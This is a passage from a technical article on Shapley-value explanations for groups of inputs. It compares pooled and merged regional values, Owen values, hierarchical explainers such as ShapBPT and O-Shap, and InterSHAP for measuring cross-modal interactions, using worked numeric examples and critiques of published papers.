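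The pooled correlation mixes models whose scores are on different scales, and Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues warn against comparing the models' average scores. Within single models, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to −0.73, so the score worked much better for some models than for others. The score was also weaker on ordinary questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one in 63% and 64% of pairs on two standard sets of questions, where 50% would be chance.

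The contradictory pictures also favour the score. They are designed so that common sense leads to the wrong answer, so a model usually has to move away from its text-only answer to be right. The total, v with everything present, already measures how far it moved. Comparing the score with the total alone would show whether dividing the total between text and image improves the prediction of errors.

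There is also evidence that lowering the score can help. The team trained eight models further on ordinary yes-or-no questions with a penalty for high LPB, calculated with the text and the image as the only two players. Compared with the same training without the penalty, accuracy on the contradictory pictures was 4.5 percentage points higher on average, and seven of the eight models improved. Models again score higher on this test by departing from their text-only answers, so the result does not show that the penalty would help on questions that call for common sense.

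In another experiment, an automatic search was run for instructions that lowered LPB on each question, without access to the image, the question or the correct answer. The search corrected 113 of 374 wrong answers by Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 7 for a fixed neutral instruction. Since any change to a wrong true-or-false answer corrects it, the search would improve the model's overall accuracy only if it left most right answers unchanged.

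## When the pooled total differs from the value of the whole region

In the three-patch example from the first section, region A has a pooled value of 6, the sum of its patches' SHAP values of 4 and 2. If A instead enters the calculation as one player, its two patches are always present or absent together. The four possible coalitions then score 0 for nothing, 2 for A, 1 for b and 9 for both. A raises the score by 2 if it is added first and by 9 − 1 = 8 if it is added second, so its merged value is the average, 5, and b's is 4. A's share falls from 67% to 56%, although both calculations are exact and use the same network, image and replacement.

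### Three claims about adding values

Papers often justify pooling by pointing out that SHAP values are additive. That can mean any of three things:

- A player's values for several outputs add up to its value for the sum of those outputs. This is additivity.
- The values of all the players add up to the total. This is completeness.
- The values of some of the players add up to the value that those players would get as a single player.

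The first two hold for all exact Shapley values. The third doesn't follow from them, because the three-patch example satisfies both and still gives A a value of 6 one way and 5 the other.

Parcalabescu and Frank calculate MM-SHAP, the text share, from absolute token values. Reading it as the weight of the text as a whole requires the third claim. They argue that fair payouts and additivity allow them to combine the tokens' values by modality. But they illustrate additivity with a soccer match, in which a player's payouts for the two halves add up. This illustrates the first claim, which concerns one player in two games rather than two players in one game.

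Fairness doesn't make the pooled total equal the value of the whole region, because a fair division depends on who the players are. Suppose a model's matching score rises only when the input contains the word "dog" and three patches that show the dog. A fair division among these four players gives the text a quarter of the rise, while a fair division between text and image gives it half. Parcalabescu and Frank chose the first kind, letting coalitions mix words with patches and grouping the values afterwards. Their text share is therefore a well-defined summary of token values, but the properties they cite don't make it the value of the text as one player. They also cite additivity to justify averaging shares over a dataset. Additivity doesn't apply to shares, because they are ratios, but averaging them is a reasonable way to describe a dataset even without that justification.

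*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces a language model's answer back to the tokens of a document in its prompt. For each token of the answer, the method looks for places in the document where the preceding words resemble the answer so far. In the version tested, v(S) is 1 if the closest match among the document tokens in S is the token the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. To score a sentence of the document against a whole answer, the method adds values over the answer's tokens, then over the sentence's tokens. The paper correctly cites linearity for the first sum. The second sum needs the third claim, and the paper gives no separate justification for it.

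The second step can change the shares. Suppose the three closest matches are all copies of the right token, two in one sentence and one in another, and any one of them is enough. Each copy gets 1/3, so the sentences get 2/3 and 1/3. If the sentences were the players, each would get 1/2. Xiao and colleagues identified the right source passage for 92.5% of 1,319 questions with the model Llama 3, compared with 83.9% for a method based on the similarity of the model's internal representations. This is good evidence that their values can be used to find sources, but the test doesn't check whether the shares are the right size.

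### What each total does with a joint effect

Dividends show exactly where the two totals part. Take a set of t pixels with a dividend of d. Suppose q of the pixels lie in region R and the whole set touches r regions. Then

- pooling gives R d × q/t, the fraction of the set's pixels that lie in R
- merging gives R d × 1/r, an equal part for each region that the set touches.

The first line follows from the rule that each member of a set gets an equal part of its dividend. For the second, the score of a coalition of regions is the sum of the dividends of all the pixel sets inside it. The dividend of a group of regions is therefore the sum over the pixel sets that touch all of those regions and no others, and the same rule divides it equally among the regions. Subtracting gives

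merged value − pooled value = Σ d × (1/r − q/t)

where the sum runs over every set that touches R. In the example, the only set that touches both regions contains all three patches, so the difference for A is 6 × (1/2 − 2/3) = −1.

A set contributes nothing to the difference if it lies inside one region, or if it has the same number of pixels in every region it touches. Joint effects of two pixels therefore never make the totals differ. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021), which measures how much groups of inputs reduce a model's error over a dataset, similarly states that two-way interactions between groups cancel. This is true for pairs of inputs but not for every joint effect of two groups, since the three-patch example has only two regions and its totals differ by 1.

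The same paper proposes using the difference to measure higher-order interactions between groups. A large difference proves that such interactions exist, but a small one doesn't rule them out. Positive and negative dividends can offset each other, and a joint effect of four pixels, two in each region, adds nothing to the difference.

Game theorists often merge one group into a single player and leave everyone else separate. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) does this to help an outside decision-maker choose a group, such as police deciding which members of a terrorist network to remove. If a pattern with dividend d needs t players, q of them in the group, the merged group gets d × 1/(t − q + 1), because each outsider still counts as a separate player. For example, if a pattern needs 50 pixels of the heart and 50 of the lungs, the lungs get half of its dividend if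 pixel values are pooled or both organs are merged, but only 1/51, about 2%, if the lungs alone are merged.

Values found by merging one region at a time also don't add up to the total. In the three-patch example, A gets 5 when its patches merge, and b gets 3 when A's patches stay separate, for a sum of 8 instead of 9. Regional shares should therefore come from merging all the regions at once, and "merged value" below means a value computed that way.

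Flores and colleagues also describe Segal's result that merging two players lowers their combined value if outsiders make them more complementary, and raises it if outsiders make them less complementary. In the example, a1 and a2 achieve something together only when b is present, so merging lowers their combined value by 1.

### Cutting a region more finely

Pooled values also depend on how many players a region contains. The table shows how much of the joint 6 the pieces of A receive in total when A is cut into k pieces and b stays whole.

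| What produces the 6 | A's part | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every piece of A, together with b | 6k/(k + 1) | 3 | 4 | 5.45 | 5.94 |
| Any one piece of A, together with b | 6/(k + 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the last of the k + 1 players to join adds the 6, and that player belongs to A in k out of every k + 1 orders. In the second row, a piece of A adds the 6 only if b joins before every piece of A, which happens in one out of every k + 1 orders. When A is merged into a single player, its share is 3 in every column.

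Cutting a region into more pieces therefore raises its pooled share when the pieces are complementary and lowers it when they are redundant. If A is cut into 100 pieces, its pooled share of the total of 9, including its own effect of 2, is 88% with complementary pieces and 23% with redundant ones. When the pieces are merged into a single feature, A's share is 56% in both cases.

The directions reverse if b can replace A instead of completing it. With b alone being enough, A gets 6k/(k + 1) if any single piece of A is also enough, and 6/(k + 1) if the pieces of A are enough only together. Redundancy within a region can therefore raise or lower its pooled share, depending on how the region relates to the rest of the image.

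If region A is cut into k pieces and region b into m, A gets k/(k + m) of a joint effect that needs every piece of both regions. If the effect needs only one piece from each region, no matter which, A gets m/(k + m). For lungs of 9,000 pixels and a heart of 1,000, the lungs get 90% of the effect in the first case and 10% in the second.

Analysts often don't choose the number of pieces in a region. A language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may cut a rare drug name into five tokens and leave a common one whole. If an answer depends on the full name and one word of the question, the name's pooled share of the joint effect is 5/6 for the rare drug and 1/2 for the common one.

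Tabular data has the same problem when the same facts can be recorded in different ways. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives an example from credit scoring. A model predicts the probability of default from income and the numbers of shorter and longer late payments. The client has 0 shorter late payments, 40 longer ones and an income value of 20, and the baseline is all zeros. The longer late payments alone push the probability to almost 1, and so does income alone, so each gets half. A second version of the model uses the total number of late payments in place of the number of shorter ones. It makes identical predictions, but now three inputs can each push the probability to almost 1, so the two payment inputs together get 2/3. The merged value of the two payment inputs is 1/2 in both versions.

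This discrepancy comes from explaining the probability rather than the logit, or log-odds, which in the lending example is a weighted sum of the inputs. Late payments contribute 80 to the log-odds and income contributes 20, whichever version the lender uses and whether the analyst pools or merges. Explaining a logit won't remove every joint effect from a deep network, but it removes those that the final conversion to probabilities creates.

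### When the two totals agree

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proves that pooled and merged values are equal when two conditions hold. The first is additive separability, meaning the model's score is a sum of functions that each use only one group's inputs. The second is that the groups are statistically independent. Each group's value is then its function's output for the input minus that function's average output.

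They need the second condition because they use conditional replacement. With a single baseline or marginal replacement, separability is enough, because the model remains a sum of separate functions no matter how its inputs are correlated.

With conditional replacement, correlation can make the gap large even when the network uses only one pixel. In the hospital-label example from the section on replacements, the network used only pixel L in the label, and the lung pixel P always matched it. If the lung has k such pixels, revealing any one of the k + 1 pixels determines the network's output, so they all get equal values and the lung's pooled share is k/(k + 1). Ten lung pixels therefore get 91% of the total, although the network ignores them all. When the lung is treated as one player, it gets 50%, which still overstates how much the network uses it, but the error doesn't grow with resolution.

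The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Besner (2021), in *Disjointly productive players and the Shapley value*, proves that if no joint effect involves both of two players, merging them gives the merged player the sum of their values and leaves every other player's value unchanged. By repeating this step, an analyst can merge the pixels in every region without changing any region's total, provided that no joint effect involves two pixels from the same region. Few image regions meet that condition, because networks recognise shapes and textures from combinations of neighbouring pixels.

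Jullum and colleagues also measured the gap in simulations. They drew ten inputs from a normal distribution, with correlations from 0 to 0.9, and divided them into either five pairs or three groups of up to four inputs. They compared pooled and merged values for 100 test cases. One family of models was linear, and the other summed the cosines of the inputs. Each family had a version without interactions, one with interactions inside groups and one with interactions between groups.

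For the linear family, interactions between groups did not widen the gap, but correlation did. The gaps were larger with three groups than with five. The researchers suggest that larger groups make the pooled values more variable. The cosine models behaved similarly without interactions and with interactions inside groups. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The gap stayed small when the correlation between groups was small, which confirms that dependence inside a group does not widen the gap.

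One result doesn't fit. The cosine model with interactions between groups had a large gap even when all the inputs were independent, and more correlation did not seem to increase it. Its interactions had the form

h(a, b) = ab + ab² + a²b

with a and b always in different groups. For independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, knowing only a gives an expected value of a, because b averages 0 and b² averages 1. Knowing only b gives b. The dividends are therefore a, b and, for the pair, h(a, b) − a − b. Both methods divide the pair's dividend equally between the two groups. The model adds up seven of these terms and ten functions of single inputs, so the exact gap is zero for every test case.

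Sampling error is an obvious possible cause of the gap. The researchers estimated each average from 1,000 random draws, and they note that the resulting error keeps the measured gap above zero even when both conditions hold. Sampling error would also explain why the gap didn't grow with correlation.

But they scaled every model's predictions to a standard deviation of 1, so the typical error of one estimated average is at most 1/√1000, or about 0.03. The same limit applies to the linear model with interactions between groups, which showed no such gap. So sampling error can explain at most part of the gap. A rerun with 100,000 draws would shrink any gap due to noise to about a tenth of its size. Until someone finds the cause, the result shouldn't count as evidence that nonlinear two-way interactions make pooled values differ from merged ones. The calculation with dividends shows that this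 difference depends on how many inputs from each group take part in an interaction, not on whether the interaction is linear.

### Integrated gradients and Banzhaf values

With integrated gradients, pooling and merging always give the same total. Let a single dial s for region R fade all its pixels together from the baseline b to the image x. By the chain rule, at any point on the straight path,

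rate of change of the score as s turns = Σ over i in R of (x_i − b_i) × (gradient for pixel i)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the merged value on the left and the sum of the pixels' values on the right, so the two are equal. GradientSHAP has the same property, apart from sampling error.

However, the totals from integrated gradients depend on the network's scores for partly faded images. Suppose a1, a2 and b can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the score is 2a1 + b + 6 × a1 × a2 × b. Integrated gradients gives A 6 of the total of 9. If the last term is instead 6 × √(a1 × a2) × b, A gets 5. The two networks give identical scores whenever each patch is fully present or fully absent, so their Shapley values are the same. Integrated gradients removes the disagreement between pooling and merging, but A's share is 67% or 56% depending on how the network scores partly faded patches.

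Regional totals from integrated gradients can also move in the wrong direction. *Why Groups Matter* has an example in which two late-payment inputs each raise the log-odds of default by 10 per unit, and a third input lowers them by 10 per unit. All three inputs start at 2. When the first rises to 4, default becomes more likely, but the payment group's attribution falls from 2.00 to 1.50 with integrated gradients and from 1.33 to 1.16 with pooled Shapley values. The merged value stays at 1.00 because the payments alone already push the probability to almost 1. As in the earlier credit example, all three methods give sensible results on the log-odds, where the group's value rises from 40 to 60.

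Chen and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a model of real credit data. When they changed one of a client's late payments from 30–59 days overdue to 60–89 days, the late-payment group's total fell with pooled Shapley values and integrated gradients. It did not fall with Owen values, which divide a group's merged value among its members.

Another candidate is the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's effect over all coalitions with equal weight instead of over orders of arrival. Each member of a set of t players gets 1/2^(t − 1) of the set's dividend. According to Besner, Lehrer established in 1988 that when two players merge, the new player's Banzhaf value is the sum of their old ones. In the three-patch example, the Banzhaf values are 2 + 6/4 = 3.5 for a1 and 1.5 for a2, so A gets 5 whether the analyst pools or merges.

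This works only for pairs. If A has k pieces and the joint 6 appears only when all of them and b are present, the pieces' values total 6k/2^k, which is 3 for one or two pieces, 2.25 for three and 0.06 for ten. An analyst can't repeat the step to build up a larger region, because merging two players changes the values of the others. Patch b goes from 2.5 to 4 when A's two patches are merged. Banzhaf values also lack completeness. The three patches' values add up to 7.5 instead of 9, so percentages would need rescaling to sum to 100%.

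### Valuing a region by its removal

Kępczyński and Skibski object to both the pooled and the merged value with an example of four players. A and B produce one unit together, C and D produce another, and no other pair produces anything. The pair A and B has a pooled value of 1, and also a merged value of 1 if no other players merge. The pair A and C has the same two values, even though removing A and C stops all production and removing A and B stops only half.

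Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, adds up dividend/t for every set that contains at least one member of the group, where t is the set's size. Each such set counts once, however many members it shares with the group. The pair A and B then gets 1/2, and the pair A and C gets 1. The researchers derive the formula by treating a group's value as the drop in a game's potential when the group leaves. The potential is the sum of dividend/t over all sets.

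This is useful for deciding which group to remove, but it doesn't give shares that add up to the total. In the three-patch example, A gets 2 + 6/3 = 4 and b gets 1 + 6/3 = 3, which leaves 2 of the total of 9 unassigned. The values also shrink as the pixels get smaller. If a pattern needs 1,000 pixels and 500 of them lie in the lungs, the lungs get only a thousandth of its dividend. The Union Shapley value makes more sense when the players are already whole regions and the question is about removing several of them.

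### Networks that agree on every real image

Two networks can make the same predictions on all real data and still have different SHAP values. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) study this problem for lenders, who must explain refusals to applicants and regularly retrain their models. They want stable explanations, which change little when a model's predictions on realistic data change little.

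Values based on marginal replacement can be unstable when inputs depend on one another, because they use scores for combinations that never occur. Suppose each pixel is 0 or 1, pixels p1 and p2 are in the same region and always equal, and pixel c is in another region. One network's score is p1 × c, and another's is p1 × p2 × c, so both give the same score on every real image. For an image in which all three pixels are 1, with a black baseline, the region of p1 and p2 has a pooled share of 1/2 in the first network and 2/3 in the second. Its merged share is 1/2 in both, because merging replaces p1 and p2 together, so they never differ.

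Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent, merged values are the same under marginal and conditional replacement, which makes the marginal version stable. For pooled values to agree in this way, their theorem also requires the model to be a sum of separate functions of the groups. They recommend using a statistical measure of dependence to form the groups, so that the strongest dependence lies within them.

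Merging the pixels of each organ or object removes the unrealistic combinations inside regions but not those between regions, which are usually far fewer. Pixels on either side of an outline are closely related, and a patient's heart and lungs vary together, so merged values can still depend on unrealistic composites such as one patient's heart in another's chest.

### Choosing between the two totals

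A region's merged value doesn't depend on how finely that region is cut, but it does depend on how the analyst draws the other regions. Suppose b consists of two patches, and the joint 6 needs both of them and both patches of A. If b is one region, A's merged value is 2 + 6/2 = 5. If the analyst outlines b's patches as two regions, it is 2 + 6/3 = 4. A's pooled value is 2 + 6 × 2/4 = 5 either way. Jullum and colleagues therefore go too far in seeing no reason to prefer pooled values, even though these take longer to calculate and in general aren't the Shapley values of the game in which the groups are the players.

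We can't use these axioms to choose between the merged and pooled values either. Flores and colleagues show that, when only one group merges, the merged value is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The pooled value satisfies three of them. The fourth gives a group of c members a share of 1/(n − c + 1) when a task needs all n players, and changing that share to c/n gives the pooled value instead. Someone who accepts the fourth axiom has already assumed that a group should count as one player.

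The choice between pooled and merged values usually depends on the question. "Did the network rely more on the lungs or on the hospital's label?" compares two regions as wholes, so it calls for merged values, with the full list of regions fixed in advance. "How much of this attribution map lies inside the tumour's outline?" is about pixel values, so the pooled value answers it. Pooled values also let an analyst redraw an outline later without running the network again.

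Reporting both the pooled and merged shares is worthwhile when there are few enough regions to calculate them. Shares of 67% pooled and 65% merged would support the same conclusion. If they were 88% pooled and 56% merged, most of the region's apparent lead would come from how the pixel calculation divides the region's joint effects with other regions, and a claim that the region dominates the prediction would need other evidence.

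## Treating whole regions as players and measuring their joint effects

An analyst can compute merged values without pixel values by fixing the regions, scoring every coalition of them, and putting the scores into the Shapley formula. Ten regions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions, which take about a second on a network that scores 1,000 images per second. With a single baseline, the results have no sampling error.

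Background data multiply the number of model runs, so ten regions with 100 background images take about 102,000 runs. Having many regions is a bigger problem. In *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) give the example of 200 inputs in 30 groups, which is still far too many for exact calculation. Their method draws a random coalition of groups and a random background case together, instead of averaging every sampled coalition over the whole background. They prove that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws.

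Direct calculation is better when the question is about whole regions and there are only a few of them. 1,024 runs are also few enough to repeat with several replacements as a check.

When a whole region is treated as one player, its value doesn't show what the parts of the region contributed. Evidence for and against the score cancels within the region, as it does in a signed sum. If the hospital's label overlaps the lung's outline, the lung region gets credit for the label. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, add that a group can score highly because its members have a large effect together or because several of them are important individually, and the group's value doesn't distinguish the two.

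An analyst who suspects a mixture can split the region and rerun the calculation. But the new list of regions defines a new game, and Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores across partitions. Pixels outside every outline also need their own region. If they stay visible in every coalition instead, their effect becomes part of the reference score.

### Owen values

Owen values keep the regions' merged values and also show how each region's part divides among its members. Guillermo Owen introduced them in 1977. In the three-patch example, where region A consists of a1 and a2 and region b is a single patch, the calculation goes as follows:

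1. Treat the regions as players. A gets 5 and b gets 4.
2. Divide what A adds when b is absent, which is 2. Patch a1 adds 2 whether it comes before or after a2, so a1 gets 2 and a2 gets 0.
3. Divide what A adds when b is present, which is 9 − 1 = 8. Patch a1 adds 2 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 5. Patch a2 adds 0 or 6, an average of 3.
4. Average the two divisions. Patch a1 gets (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and a2 gets (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5.

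The members' values add up to 5, A's merged value. The two always match because everything the region adds in each situation is split among its members, and the merged value is the average of what the region adds over those situations. The members' ordinary SHAP values, 4 and 2, add up to 6.

The table of six orders in the first section gives the same result. Owen values use only orders in which each region's members arrive consecutively, which excludes the two orders where b arrives between a1 and a2. The averages over the other four are 3.5, 1.5 and 4.

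For player i in a region R with r members, when there are m regions, the formula is

Owen(i) = Σ over T, Σ over K of [ |T|! × (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |K|! × (r − |K| − 1)! / r! ] × [ v(T and K with i added) − v(T and K) ]

Here T runs over all sets of other regions, each included in full, and K runs over all sets of R's other members. One weight is the Shapley weight between regions, and the other is the Shapley weight within R.

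Exact Owen values also soon require a lot of computation. If one of ten regions has 20 patches, dividing its share among them takes 2⁹ × 2²⁰ coalitions, or about 540 million. Adding more levels to the hierarchy reduces this number.

### The partition explainer and hierarchical Shap

The partition explainer in the SHAP software applies Owen's idea to a tree of regions. For an image, the tree usually starts with the full picture and repeatedly cuts each piece in half until only single pixels remain. At each cut, each half gets the average of what it adds without and with the other half, as A and b did in step 1.

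The method then has to split each half twice, once with its neighbour absent and once with it present, so the work grows about fourfold with each level. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer* notebook, the number of model runs on a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of inputs. A tree with 1,024 pieces takes about 700,000 runs, and one with 50,176 pixels takes around 1.7 billion, so users set a limit on the number of runs.

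When the explainer reaches the limit, it leaves credit on regions that it hasn't finished dividing. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook describes this as suitable for images and text, where crediting a continuous region makes sense, but less so for tables. The software spreads the credit evenly over the region's pixels, so an evenly coloured block in the map may mean only that the explainer never subdivided it.

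*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that always splits the region with the largest total next. If positive and negative contributions within a region cancel, its total is small, so the region may stay whole and appear unimportant.

According to the SHAP documentation, a group in the tree gets the credit it would have had if treated as one group, but that credit also depends on the rest of the tree. Suppose a joint effect of 6 occurs only when regions A, B and C are all present. As three equal players, they get 2 each. If the tree first separates C from A and B, C gets 3 and the others get 1.5 each. If it first separates A from B and C, A gets 3. A's share can therefore be 1.5, 2 or 3 depending on the tree, which the user may never have looked at.

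For a fixed list of organs or paragraphs, it is safer to calculate the merged values directly. Running the explainer on its default grid and adding up the SHAP values of the pixels inside an organ's outline doesn't generally give the merged value, because the grid's rectangles cut across the organ.

Hierarchical Shap, or h-Shap, saves more runs of the network by dropping irrelevant parts of the image early. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) divide the image into a few parts, calculate each part's Shapley value, and subdivide only the relevant parts. They reason that if a part doesn't contain the concept the network is meant to detect, no smaller area within it can either.

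This works for a question such as whether a scan shows a lesion anywhere. It can fail for a general score, because an area with a value of 0 may contain one part worth +3 and another worth −3. Rashid and colleagues left h-Shap out of their comparison because it only handles yes-or-no scores.

### Drawing the regions

A grid is the same for every image, but its cells split objects and mix them with their surroundings. Superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, follow visible edges better. However, the clustering doesn't account for what the pixels depict, so a white coat in front of a white wall can end up in the same superpixel as the wall.

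Researchers can fit an anatomical atlas, a labelled map of a standard brain, to each patient's brain scan. The regions then have the same names in every patient, which makes averages across patients meaningful. The fit is least reliable where a tumour or shrinkage has distorted the anatomy, which may be the area researchers want to study.

Segmentation networks can outline objects automatically. The best known, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), produces masks that overlap and leave gaps, so they can't be used as players directly. Rashid and colleagues mention a simple fix, painting the masks from largest to smallest so that every pixel ends up with one label. They also discuss Explain Any Concept, which calculates Shapley values for SAM's masks. It calculates them only once, so it can't give a separate value to anything SAM failed to outline.

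In text, joining the tokens of each word into one player removes the tokenizer's influence on the result. Sentences or paragraphs are better players for finding which source an answer came from. Deleting a whole sentence is also more likely to leave readable text than deleting single words.

Accurate outlines can make a region's value too small. If the analyst fills a dog's exact outline with grey, the network may still recognise the dog from the shape of the grey patch. Widening the outline or replacing a box around the dog reduces this problem but also removes some background.

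### Trees that follow the picture

ShapBPT replaces the partition explainer's grid with a tree fitted to the image. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring areas with the smallest distance, where

distance = (squared colour range) × (area) × √(perimeter)

and all three quantities describe the area that the merger would create. The idea is that neighbouring pixels of similar colour probably have similar Shapley values, so the explainer can leave them together and needs fewer cuts to isolate an object.

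Rashid and colleagues tested this in seven experiments, with 100, 500 and 1,000 runs per image. The tasks included classification, object detection and finding defects in hazelnuts. They measured how well the maps overlapped with hand-drawn object outlines and how the score changed as the highest-ranked pixels were added or removed. On average across the experiments, the fitted tree did better than the grid on every measure. With 100 runs it already beat most of the other methods. The exception was a test on 574 photographs with ResNet50, where the grid did slightly better when pixels were added but worse when they were removed.

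One experiment used an artificial model whose score was the fraction of the object's pixels that were visible. The correct map for this model is the object's outline, so overlap with the outline is a fair test of accuracy. The fitted tree beat the grid at every budget of model runs. This is good evidence that ShapBPT finds an object with fewer runs if the model relies on the whole object evenly. The experiment doesn't show how the tree performs when the score depends on joint effects, since this model has none.

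The team also asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps for each of four images by how much the maps helped them understand the network's prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition explainer with a grid | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the grid was clear (p = 0.00008), but its leads over GradCAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not significant at the usual 5% level. The students later said they liked its clear, crisp maps. They could not check what the network had used, so the study measures which maps people like.

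Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, make the stronger claim that grid and superpixel hierarchies are inconsistent. They want every hierarchy to satisfy the positive T-property. Under this rule, if the network recognises a dog in a small segment, it must also recognise a dog in any larger segment that contains the small one. A grid can break this rule when a larger rectangle adds confusing background.

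O-Shap finds small segments by edge detection, then merges neighbours that get similar scores when everything else is masked. The proof that this satisfies the rule assumes that a merged segment scores about the average of its parts, but this isn't always true of networks. In the three-patch example, a1 scores 2 and a2 scores 0, but together they score 2 rather than the average of 1. Owen values add up correctly for any hierarchy, whether or not it satisfies the rule.

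If no pixel in a group changes the score in any coalition, adding the whole group pixel by pixel changes nothing. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' argument that the null-player property is unsuitable for images because a group of pixels may matter when no single pixel in it does. Redundant pixels are not null players, because each of them matters when the others are absent. The method's printed weights also need correcting before use, because they multiply by a binomial coefficient where they should divide.

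In tests on photographs with outlined objects, O-Shap's maps overlapped better with the outlines than standard SHAP's did (0.338 against 0.278). On a measure based on bounding boxes, standard SHAP scored higher (0.615 against 0.471). Neither comparison tests the claim about hierarchies, because the results table has no rows for grid or superpixel versions of the same method. That claim rests on example images. The paper also lists a measure of how the output changes when pixels change, but reports no result for it.

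A map's overlap with an object's outline isn't evidence that the map is faithful when nobody knows what the network uses. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and gets a poor overlap score. A program that ignored the network and returned SAM's outline of the boat would score almost perfectly. Trees fitted to the image also produce object-shaped patches, partly because the explainer colours each area the tree hasn't split evenly.

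In the ShapBPT experiments on SwinViT, a vision transformer, the other methods all gave considerable credit to the background, and Rashid and colleagues describe their maps as confused. But the network may really have used the background, in which case crediting it was correct. ShapBPT also did better on tests that add and remove pixels, and this supports it in a way that tidy outlines don't.

### The joint effect of two regions

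A merged value still divides joint effects equally between regions. With regions as players, the analyst can report the joint effect separately. For two regions it is the pair's dividend, also called their interaction:

interaction(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing)

In the three-patch example, the joint effect is 9 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 6. The total of 9 therefore consists of 2 (22%) from A alone, 1 (11%) from b alone and 6 (67%) from both together. This breakdown is more informative than merged shares of 56% and 44%.

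A merged share also depends on dividing the joint effect equally. A's value could range from 2 (22% of the total) if it got none of the joint effect to 8 (89%) if it got all of it. The merged share of 56% is the midpoint of that range.

Like other negative dividends, a negative interaction often means that the two regions are redundant, so it doesn't show that they support different answers.

With more than two regions, the Shapley interaction index averages the same difference over the coalitions S of the other players:

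I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ]

Researchers often give half of this index to each member of the pair. A player's main effect is then its Shapley value minus its half of each interaction it takes part in. When there are only two players, a player's main effect is what it achieves alone.

With three or more players, main effects can be misleading. If a1, a2 and b are separate players, each pair has an index of 3, and the main effects are 1 for a1, −1 for a2 and 0 for b. But a2 alone has no effect, and b alone adds 1. This happens because the index assigns a joint effect of all three patches to pairs. For ten regions, the 1,024 scores also determine every dividend, so the analyst can list the largest joint effects and the regions involved in each.

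### InterSHAP and the glioma study

InterSHAP, which Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how much of a model's behaviour comes from interactions between types of data, or modalities, such as images and text. Each modality is one player. The score is the size of the interactions divided by the combined size of the interactions and main effects. For the three-patch example, with A and b as the modalities, the score is 6/9, or 67%.

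*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) applies InterSHAP to networks that predict the survival of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, from microscope slides of the tumour and measurements of gene activity (RNA). Researchers often assume that such networks do well because they learn patterns that involve both kinds of data. Each of the 575 patients required only four coalitions: neither modality, the slide alone, RNA alone, and both. The team replaced an absent modality with its average representation over the dataset. All 2,300 runs took about three minutes per network.

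They explained the logarithm of the predicted risk, which is the network's raw output. Using it, like using the logit in the credit examples, avoids joint effects that only the final conversion creates. If the slide adds 0.4 to the log-risk and RNA adds 0.6, with no interaction on that scale, a joint effect still makes up 24% of the increase in the risk itself.

| Network | Accuracy of ranking patients by risk | InterSHAP |
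|---|---|---|
| Simple concatenation | 0.636 | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 3.0% |
| Bilinear fusion | 0.819 | 3.7% |
| Gated fusion | 0.807 | 4.5% |

Accuracy here is the probability of ordering a random pair of patients correctly. RNA accounted for 52% to 60% of the attribution and slides for 37% to 44%. The more accurate networks had equal or lower interaction, which Swift and colleagues emphasise, but four networks are too few to establish a trend. The more useful finding is that accuracy rose a lot without any rise in interaction. Even bilinear fusion, which multiplies the two representations, behaved almost additively.

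The exact percentages are less certain, as the paper's worked example shows. The scores are 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with the slide alone, 0.6 with RNA alone and 1.05 with both. The paper calculates an interaction of 0.025 and divides it by 0.425 + 0.6 + 0.025 to get 2.4%. But 0.025 is only half the interaction, which is 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.05. The paper's formula also gives RNA 0.625, not 0.6, and both 0.425 and 0.625 already include the interaction. The correct division is 0.4 for the slide, 0.6 for RNA and 0.05 for the two together, so the interaction is 4.8% of the total.

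It isn't clear whether this error affects the results. For a network with only a joint effect, the printed formulas give 33%, but the team measured 99.7% on artificial data of that kind, so the software probably computes something closer to the correct version. If it does follow the printed formulas, the interactions in the table would be roughly 6% to 10%, which is still small. Cross-validation of the concatenation network gave a different figure, 1.05%.

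The choice of replacement had a larger effect. For the cross-attention network, InterSHAP was 3.0% when the replacement was average representations, 3.5% when it was another patient's data, and 12.1% when it was zeros. Swift and colleagues attribute the jump to unrealistic inputs and advise treating high interaction scores in other work with suspicion.

Small interactions make merged shares easier to trust. In the worked example, the slide's share lies between 38% and 43% however the joint effect is divided. The team couldn't establish such a narrow range for smaller regions, because computing interactions between patches of a slide would have taken more than 50,000 runs per patient, and the interactions for sets of genes changed with the random seed.

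### Interactions that cancel in the average

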